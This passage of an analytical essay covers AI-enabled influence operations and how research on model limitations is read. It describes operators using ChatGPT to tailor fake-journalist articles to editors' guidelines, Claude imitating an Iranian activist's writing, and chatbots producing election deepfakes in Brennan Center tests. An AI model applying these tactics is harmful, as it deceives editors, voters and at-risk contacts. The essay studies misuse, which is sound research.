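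But a developer can see only how its own product is used. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. OpenAI (2025) looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. That makes sense, because a request to improve the English of an opinion piece looks the same whether it comes from an honest freelancer or a propagandist. But an operator who makes only a few such requests is hard to find this way.

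The operators whom developers catch may be clumsier than those they miss. One user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes another group that had ChatGPT polish work reports revealing the group's security precautions. Operators who don't share such documents with a chatbot give investigators much less evidence.

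Platform operators can see the accounts on their own platforms, but not necessarily what the same people publish elsewhere. In March 2026 Meta stopped an Iranian campaign linked to the name "Michael Harrison", according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). An Iranian group had invented Harrison and six other journalists, and articles under its false names kept appearing until October.

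The best-known count of machine-written news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. By March 2026 it had found 3,006 "AI content farms", which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, describe as operating with little or no human oversight. NewsGuard (2026) identifies the sites using software that detects machine-written text and checks by its analysts. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That is well above the average for the year, since a doubling means about 1,500 new sites, or 125 a month. Either people had recently begun creating these sites much faster, or the software was finding sites that earlier checks had missed. The count does not measure how many people read the sites. Many of them exist to earn advertising money, often from well-known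 brands that do not know where their ads appear.

Studies of elections usually look for an effect on the result, so they could easily miss a false story that kept a few hundred people at home in one town.

### An institute with borrowed experts

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The operators were promoting the International Burke Institute, a website that presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes in unusual detail how they divided the work. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and comments, most of them in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They also used it to make logos for Telegram channels and to summarise the channels' activity in Russian.

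ChatGPT did not write the articles on the website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One of the copied articles was by three researchers, including Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute, but the website credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed, and that another did not know she was listed until Fortune contacted her. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank.

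The worst language mistakes also appeared in text that OpenAI had not linked to ChatGPT, and the operators would probably have made a better impression if they had used it for more of the writing. One article called Germany's former governing parties, known as the traffic-light coalition, "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and OpenAI concluded that somebody had probably run a Slavic text through a translation program. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI linked ChatGPT to the channel's profile picture, but not to this sentence.

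Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. There is no sign that ChatGPT's limits were the reason for the small readership.

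### The operation that reached a politician

The widest-reaching operation in OpenAI's reports used very little machine-written propaganda. OpenAI named it Dark Clark in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Its Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI did not name a culprit, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported evidence linking the operation to an organisation called Politology or La Compania. That organisation is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency.

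The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. People did much of the other work. The operators ran a research centre through an invented director called Mia Clark, and its staff in Latin America carried out interviews and wrote original research, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

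NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators also said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

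That rating depends on one politician's reaction and does not measure how many people changed their minds. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence unless someone else confirms them. Still, the Peruvian hoax required little writing. It depended on a believable sender and an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, and a model that understood language perfectly would have added little to either.

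### Articles that editors accepted

The Iranian group with the seven invented journalists is harder to reconcile with the view that writing ability is unimportant. From July 2025 to October 2026, the group placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, most of them on the war between Iran and the United States. OpenAI called the operation Bogus Bylines and thought it looked like the work of a company running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the company.

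According to Mina, the operators asked ChatGPT to assess a draft in English against a particular publication's guidelines for contributors. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote a covering email to the editor. So a person reviewed each article before it went out. The operators also created social media profiles for the journalists, so that an editor who looked up a name would find some apparent confirmation.

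One of the journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was supposedly an American freelance writer, but location information on his accounts pointed to Iran. His writing raised no suspicion at the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida newspaper that published one of his columns. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, considered the column thoughtful. He did not check who Hoskins was because the column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years.

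The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles did better. One of the publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, although only some of them would have seen any one article. OpenAI compared the campaigns its Russian and Iranian users had described and found that stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

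Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an operation like theirs would have struggled to write a few years earlier. The size of the audience depended on distribution in this case, but good writing helped the operators get it. ChatGPT's limits did not hold them back, at least on the articles that editors accepted. We can't say more without knowing how many articles editors rejected and why.

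The articles were also not necessarily false. Mina notes that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American policy and still deceive readers about who was making it. Fact-checking would not catch that deception.

### News sites with no newsroom

A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News is closer to fake news in the usual sense. OpenAI (2024) banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to produce long articles in English and French, short comments, and images. The articles appeared on websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. The operation looked like the work of a marketing company. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the same people had returned a year later and were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

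Their return shows that losing access to one developer's model did not stop them, but they may not have found any readers, since a marketing company can keep working as long as a client pays. Another network, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, used ChatGPT to create names and profile pictures for two Facebook pages that posed as news outlets, but neither page had any followers. The network's TikTok accounts had obvious mistakes, such as a Korean name on an account that commented in Urdu. A person could have fixed that in seconds, but doing so would not have brought the pages any readers.

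An American site called The Wire by Acutus also automated the newsroom. It had published 94 articles since late December, according to Tom's Hardware, whose headline linked the site to an OpenAI super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns). Software drafted the stories, reviewed them, and emailed real people for quotes under invented reporters' names. One recipient thought an email was slightly off because its questions were loaded and it offered only a written interview. He passed it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI safety group, who ran the site's archive through a detector. The detector classed 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written.

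This is the only one of these cases in which the machine's work led directly to exposure, and it also had the least human supervision. That fits the argument that a model's weaknesses matter more when nobody checks its messages. But the clues were not failures of comprehension. An automated reporter cannot easily phone anyone, and whoever set up the system may have wanted loaded questions. By the time someone became suspicious, the site had published dozens of articles.

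### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million. The dollar figure for the 2024 elections was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One advertisement showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". The project thought its count was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. However, the count includes any advertisement made with AI, whether or not it deceived anyone.

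The average is about $620,000 per advertisement. Making a video with AI costs very little, so most of that money presumably paid for showing the advertisements to voters. Campaigns with large budgets can buy distribution, which covert operators mostly have to get by trickery.

There was less evidence of covert foreign activity. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that all three countries were using AI for propaganda, and that officials feared they would direct it at the midterms. Despite the headline, it was not clear that they were doing so. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had declined. The lack of known cases is less reassuring because fewer people are sharing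 what they find.

Tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggest what a propagandist could have obtained. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that six chatbots all refused to endorse common false claims about elections, even under pressure. But every tool asked for false images, video or audio produced something convincing. Some tools complied only in part. Runway drew a person tampering with mail but left out the ballots, and Gemini added them when the researchers asked. Meta AI garbled some of the text in a fake executive order, which was a technical limitation, but most of the other obstacles came from developers' decisions about what their products should refuse.

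A chatbot that refuses to endorse a false claim may still write a news story containing it, so the results for text may be too reassuring. All of this evidence dates from before the vote, so it shows what campaigns produced and what chatbots would produce, but not whether any of it changed how people voted.

### The case that distribution matters more

The cases so far mostly support a sceptical position that researchers took before any of the cases came to light. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are "overblown". They considered three common worries: that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and make it more personal.

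They reply to the argument about quantity that false stories were never scarce, and that the number of readers is limited by how many people want such stories and how many the stories can reach. Extra supply may then make no difference. Suppose that people who like false political stories read a million of them a month in total, and that 1,000 such stories are available. Each story is read 1,000 times on average. If language models increase the number of stories to 10,000, each is read 100 times on average, and the total is still a million. The operators of the Burke Institute website did not need a model to fill it, since copying other people's articles was free.

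Better quality may not help propagandists much either. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon works, summarises the argument that quality can conflict with a propagandist's other goals, such as making a message seem authentic. A shaky, badly lit video may look more genuine than a polished one. To personalise messages, a propagandist still needs data about people and a way to reach each of them, which a better writing tool does not provide. Most people ignore such messages anyway. Personal information also added little in the experiments with conversational models.

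Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, made a similar point to Michigan Public in 2024. He said AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. In late 2025 he was still describing AI as "new tools to do the same old job".

After the 2024 elections, two of the three sceptics, Simon and Altay, returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They have kept their main claim, although the "(Yet)" in the title leaves room for a change of mind. Their conclusion is about election outcomes and does not rule out smaller effects. It also predates the Iranian articles and the Peruvian school event.

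This is a good reason to give fake news a lower priority, and it doesn't depend on whether models understand language. Someone who accepts it doesn't need to cite failures on negation or missing hats, and has no reason to reconsider when a new model passes those tests, but should reconsider if models start to help with distribution.

There are some signs of this. In the invented example, the million readings come from people who were looking for false stories. The Iranian articles reached people reading a newspaper they already trusted, so good writing added readers who weren't looking for false stories. Models can also write code, and OpenAI's June 2026 report describes operators who asked ChatGPT to write programs to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

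Chatbots may also be a new way to distribute disinformation. John Mark Dougan ran a Russian disinformation network of 167 websites, including the Boston Times, that used AI to write their content. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about 19 false stories from the network, the chatbots debunked a story 245 times and declined to answer 144 times, but repeated some of the stories as fact, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A website with hardly any visitors could therefore reach people who ask a chatbot about the news. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary.

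The chatbots that the Brennan Center tested in 2026 did much better, but the test used some of the best-known election falsehoods, which fact-checkers had been rebutting for years. A new false story about a closed polling station would be a harder test. A chatbot that repeated it would be mistakenly spreading someone else's deception, and better understanding would directly reduce that harm.

### Harm that audience figures miss

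The argument about demand also has little bearing on fraud. A fraudster contacts victims directly and needs only a few of them. If 20 people each lose $5,000, the fraudster has taken $100,000, while a propaganda campaign with an audience of 20 would be a complete failure. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) begin with romance scams, and two of the report's seven named operations were frauds. For these cases, the number of victims and their losses would be much better measures than views or followers.

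Targeted deception can do serious damage with an even smaller audience. Mina describes an Anthropic investigation from September 2026, in which someone gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know that someone was using AI to impersonate him. If those people confided in the activist, a single successful conversation could put one of them in danger. The model's limits might well matter here, because a friend would notice if the activist forgot something he had said the week before. But the 8,400 posts would make his style easier to imitate, and the operator could correct a bad reply before sending it.

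Audience figures also leave out the effects on trust. After the Hoskins column came to light, PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, and other publications removed articles or reviewed their procedures. Newspapers like the Port St. Joe Star can publish outside contributors cheaply because they take a writer's identity on trust. If they have to verify every contributor, some of the burden will fall on honest freelancers, and those without an established name will find it hardest to prove who they are. The evidence for this so far is a handful of editors' decisions, much less than researchers have on persuasion, but those editors had to act whether or not any reader had changed their mind about Iran.

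## What readers conclude from findings about limits

Editors changed their rules after learning about the Iranian articles, so news about what AI can do sometimes leads people to guard against it. News about what AI cannot do might make them less careful. Most people, including most researchers, learn about a limitation secondhand, from a headline or a sentence in a later paper, which may not say which model failed or on what task.

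### Old results cited as current ones

Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims that imply that the best systems are less capable than they are. His clearest example begins with a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who wrote a program that added misleading text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test in which a system answers questions about a passage. The added text fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for one of those systems and two later ones.

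| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, harder set | Altered passages, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the harder set and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the harder passages than on the originals, so some of the weakness remained.

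Later papers nevertheless cited the 2017 result as if it described the systems of their day. Bowman's main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which cited the result to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave on unfamiliar data. The claim may have been true, but a test of 2017 systems could not show that.

Part of the problem is that analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, it was two years. Models can improve a lot in that time. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer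 model, DeBERTa, got 96% right. Bowman notes that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on the newer models with little extra work.

Anyone who reviews research on the limits of language models will compare the successes of current models with the failures of older ones. The failures can look so basic that the successes seem hard to believe.

Other papers wrongly credited Bender and Koller with claims about how models behave. Utama and colleagues (2020) cited them for the finding that models exploit biased patterns in their data, although Bender and Koller's argument is about what a system can learn from text in principle. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited them as showing that text alone cannot teach meaning, then proposed a new way to train a model on text, which cannot solve the problem if Bender and Koller are right.

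Bowman also objects to the way researchers report scores on tests built from questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly and a researcher builds a new test from the other 100. The model will score 0% on the new test, despite scoring 99% on the original questions. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited results from such a test to say that language models ignore negation. Someone could easily misrepresent the negation study by Yoon and colleagues in a similar way, by shortening its results to "models do not understand the word 'not'".

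Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available model, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

### Why users may stop listening to critics

Bowman thinks underclaiming can make it harder to prevent harm. Researchers worried about a system may stress its limits in the hope that companies will not use it. But a company that has seen the system work has little reason to believe claims that it does not understand language, and may then distrust the same researchers when they warn of harm.

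Suppose a company uses a model to sort job applications, and a researcher tells the managers that language models do not understand what they read. The managers have watched the model pick out qualified candidates for a year, so they decide the researcher is out of touch. When the researcher later shows that the model marks down applicants with foreign names, the managers ignore that too, although this time the researcher is right. The model's mistakes harm the applicants, not the company, so nothing in the managers' own experience shows them that they are wrong.

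The argument needs some adjustment for misuse. A propagandist would not stop if a researcher asked, so the people who need to listen are developers, platforms, editors and officials. If they have used a model to write good reports and speeches, they will find it hard to believe that it writes too badly to fool anyone. Bowman also argues that people cannot prepare for more effective misinformation campaigns unless they know what models can already do. An editor who believes that machine-written articles are full of obvious mistakes may check only clumsily written articles.

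Bowman supports this with reasoning alone. He did not survey companies or test whether a mistaken claim about understanding makes people discount a later warning. The managers in the example might separate the two claims, since they can check a table of scores by applicants' names without deciding whether the model understands anything. His argument is strongest when both claims are broad and the listener has to take the critic's word for the warning.

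### Replies to Bowman

Ordinary academic incentives explain many of Bowman's examples of underclaiming better than his own account, which is that underclaiming is often a well-meant response to hype. Researchers who present a new method, as Jang and Lukasiewicz did, benefit if existing methods look weak. Someone trying to counter hype would be unlikely to criticize language models and then announce a better one in the same paper. Researchers who write broad reviews also copy descriptions of old results without checking whether they still hold. If this is right, asking researchers to be less zealous in countering hype will not help much. Peer reviewers would have to check claims about failures as carefully as claims about success.

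His evidence also shows that underclaiming happens, not how common it is. He chose the papers that cite Jia and Liang by hand, from highly cited recent work, and does not say what share of all such citations were misleading. The ten conference papers were a random sample, but a small one. If a quarter of the papers in that part of the conference had studied a newer model, a sample of ten would still have missed all of them about 6% of the time:

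0.75^10 ≈ 0.056

So the sample is good evidence that most of these papers studied older models, but not that nearly all did. The counts are also from 2021, and by 2026 some researchers were testing current models within months, as Yang and Wang did with their impossible mechanics problems.

Bowman says that overclaiming also does damage, because it can encourage people to use unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous. His example is a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, which he thinks greatly overstated what the system could do. Exaggeration can also reach governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described how talk of "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, had spread from Silicon Valley to the British prime minister and the American president. For people deciding how much to worry about fake news, underclaiming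 may lead them to neglect real misuse, and overclaiming may lead them to spend money guarding against campaigns that no model could yet run.

### The reception of *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), received far more attention than most findings about model limits. The researchers tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

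One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

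Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less before answering, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help.

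Scoring whole solutions makes a decline look sudden. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi if a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and its mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves needed | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

A model that gets 99 in 100 moves right would seem to collapse between five disks and ten, even if it were no worse at choosing each move. But accumulated errors cannot explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10.

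The best-known objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving such puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short, not failing to reason. When he asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they did very well. He ran too few trials for a firm result, and he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

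The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550, and Claude was allowed 64,000. He replies that models may stop early even when they could continue, but the models in the study often made an illegal move long before the end. Writing a program also tests a different skill from carrying out its steps. The program is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it and still lose track of the disks.

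Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because models had already failed on smaller puzzles. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its word choice, and its accuracy still collapsed.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, but Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across when the boat held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. But Gemini was not one of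 the original models, so its success on the small puzzles may mean only that it was better at them than those models were.

The corrected finding is that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long or tightly constrained sequences of moves by writing them down. Much of the press drew broader conclusions. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025), published the day before the date on Lawsen's comment, said in its subheading that the paper raised doubts about the race to match human intelligence. In *Siri, are you okay?*, Lee (2025) told readers of an Australian trade magazine that Apple had found these faults in its own AI models, but the paper tested no Apple models.

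The blog post *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims. According to Mind Matters, the column's headline was "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". Mims wrote that the researchers had found little evidence of reasoning anywhere near the level that the models' makers claimed. He named overestimating AI and trusting it too much as one of its biggest dangers, and did not conclude that its limits made it safe.

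Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating" and thought the chances of such models leading to human-level AI were "truly remote". He also admitted that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. This seriously weakens his conclusion, because it would be odd to infer from the same failure that people cannot reason. Models have since contributed to computer-checked mathematics, so failing at eight disks was a poor guide to what they could achieve.

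Some readers took the finding further. After Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, told Guardian readers to rethink the hype, the newspaper printed two letters, by Hayman and Taylor, under the title *How AI pales in the face of human intelligence and ingenuity*. Hayman agreed with Marcus about the limits of larger models, but went beyond what any experiment with disks and pegs could show by arguing that what AI really lacks is the qualities people have from being alive.

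Others dismissed the paper. Fortune (2025) reported wide criticism that it missed the practical point, because language models work very well in real use "regardless of what's happening inside the model". Bowman predicted that people who had seen a system work would react this way. His more worrying prediction was that they would then ignore warnings about harm, but the article does not show that anyone did.

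Readers in this case quickly turned a result about four puzzles into a verdict on AI in general, but the evidence doesn't show them concluding that misuse is less of a problem. Neither Mims's column nor Marcus's essay on the "knockout blow" discusses propaganda or fake news. Marcus had argued years earlier that unreliable models suit propagandists, so at least one prominent critic does not find such limits reassuring.

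### How wording changes what people infer

*The Illusion of Thinking* states in its abstract that leading reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Linguists call this a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it covers. Fewer people read the paper's limitations section, which describes the test puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

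Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how much this kind of wording matters. Their 432 participants included 192 laypeople, whom they defined as people without a postgraduate or professional degree. The other 240 had such a degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Everyone read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. For each conclusion, they saw one of three versions at random: a generic one, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense one, or one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

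| Compared with the generic version | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

These averages also include 100 sets of answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The past tense made a conclusion seem modestly narrower, by about 9% of the scale's range, and very slightly more credible, so researchers who use it need not fear that readers will doubt them.

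Experts read generic conclusions more narrowly than laypeople do. Psychologists rated their scope 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points narrower. A researcher who writes "language models do not understand negation" may mean the models in the study and expect colleagues to know that, while a lay reader takes it to mean language models in general. Changing to the past tense also affected psychologists' ratings about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues mention an earlier study in which laypeople saw no difference in scope between the generic and past-tense wordings. Careful wording may therefore help laypeople least, although they are the most likely to overgeneralise.

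Chatbots may lead readers to draw even broader conclusions from research findings. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both rated generic conclusions as applying more widely than laypeople did. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT chose the generic wording 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Earlier work they cite found that language models often replace qualified claims with generic ones when summarising research. A chatbot asked about a study of chatbots' limits could therefore describe those limits more sweepingly than the researchers did.

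None of the 18 conclusions was about AI, and readers rated scope on a scale from the people studied to everyone. Readers may generalise differently about models, which change every few months. The experiment also measured only what readers thought a finding covered, not what they would do about it.

### Whether one worry displaces another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came closer to measuring priorities. They tested whether warnings that AI could destroy humanity distract people from present harms, as critics often argue. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that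 ChatGPT had rewritten in the same style. Everyone then rated various risks, including immediate ones such as bias, job losses and misinformation.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate risks varied:

| Rating of immediate risks | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
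|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, which the critics would expect, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

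Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". A commentary, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and argued that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments cannot support that general a claim. People can rate every risk on a list highly, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, which is quite different from hearing the same message for years.

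The result applies only partly to limitation findings. It suggests that people can gain a new worry about AI without losing an old one, so someone who reads that models give bad medical advice may still worry about fake news. But headlines about extinction imply that AI is powerful, and limitation findings imply the opposite. In the first experiment, stories about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. If people judge all of AI's dangers partly by how capable they think it is, a story about weakness could reduce their concern about misuse. Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with that concern either falling or persisting.

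### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tested whether reading about a limitation makes people less concerned about misuse. The test would be quite simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four short news stories:

| Group | Story |
|---|---|
| Control | A scientific result that has nothing to do with AI |
| Precise | Eight named models often gave the same answer when a question included "not" |
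| Sweeping | The same result, reported as "language models do not understand language" |
| Precise, with context | The precise story, plus a sentence saying that models with such faults have still changed people's minds in experiments |

Afterwards, participants would rate how worried they were about models' mistakes and about several kinds of misuse, and divide an imaginary budget between the two. Both measures are necessary because a reader might move money towards preventing mistakes while staying as worried about misuse as before. That reader has reasonably treated the finding as a warning about mistakes. A drop in worry about misuse would show that a reader had treated it as a reassurance.

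The kinds of misuse should include one that the fault would hardly hinder, such as a fake article that a person edits, and one that it might hinder, such as a fraud that a model runs alone for weeks. Careful readers would become less worried only about the fraud. If worry about the edited article fell just as much, people would be making the same inference as the reader of the negation study. Comparing the precise and sweeping groups would show how much of the drop in worry came from the wording, and the last group would show whether one extra sentence could prevent the drop.

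The effect of a single story is likely to be small, so the experiment would have to be large. Each group needs about 16/d² people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups, which is more than in any one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments but fewer than in the three combined. Asking the same questions before and after the story could halve that number if people's two sets of answers were closely related, but it might reveal the purpose of the study.

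Members of the public do not set research budgets, so a second version of the study should recruit people who do, such as grant reviewers and officials. After reading one of the stories, they could score the same set of funding proposals, some for reducing models' mistakes and some for preventing misuse. Recruiting thousands of them would be hard. With 200 in each of two groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a smaller shift in how they spend the money.

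## How the two lines of research depend on each other

Some research helps address both models' mistakes and misuse, even when the two compete for funding. Researchers measuring what models get wrong have developed some of the tools used in research on mitigating misuse, and have found weaknesses in its defences. Developers who want to prevent misuse have also had to measure carefully what their models can do.

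### Answers that repeat common falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 replied that it can help. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods. A model gives them because they are common in its training text, so a model that predicts that text better may give them more often.

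Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so even "no comment" qualified. The best model they tested, GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. The researchers had removed many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% understates how truthful it was on ordinary questions.

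The scores are now out of date, but they gave developers reason to try different methods. Making models bigger seemed unlikely to help, so Lin and colleagues recommended fine-tuning them for something other than imitating text from the web. They also trained a version of GPT-3 to judge whether answers to these questions were true. It matched human judgments 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training, which gave other researchers an inexpensive way to check whether a change had made a model more truthful.

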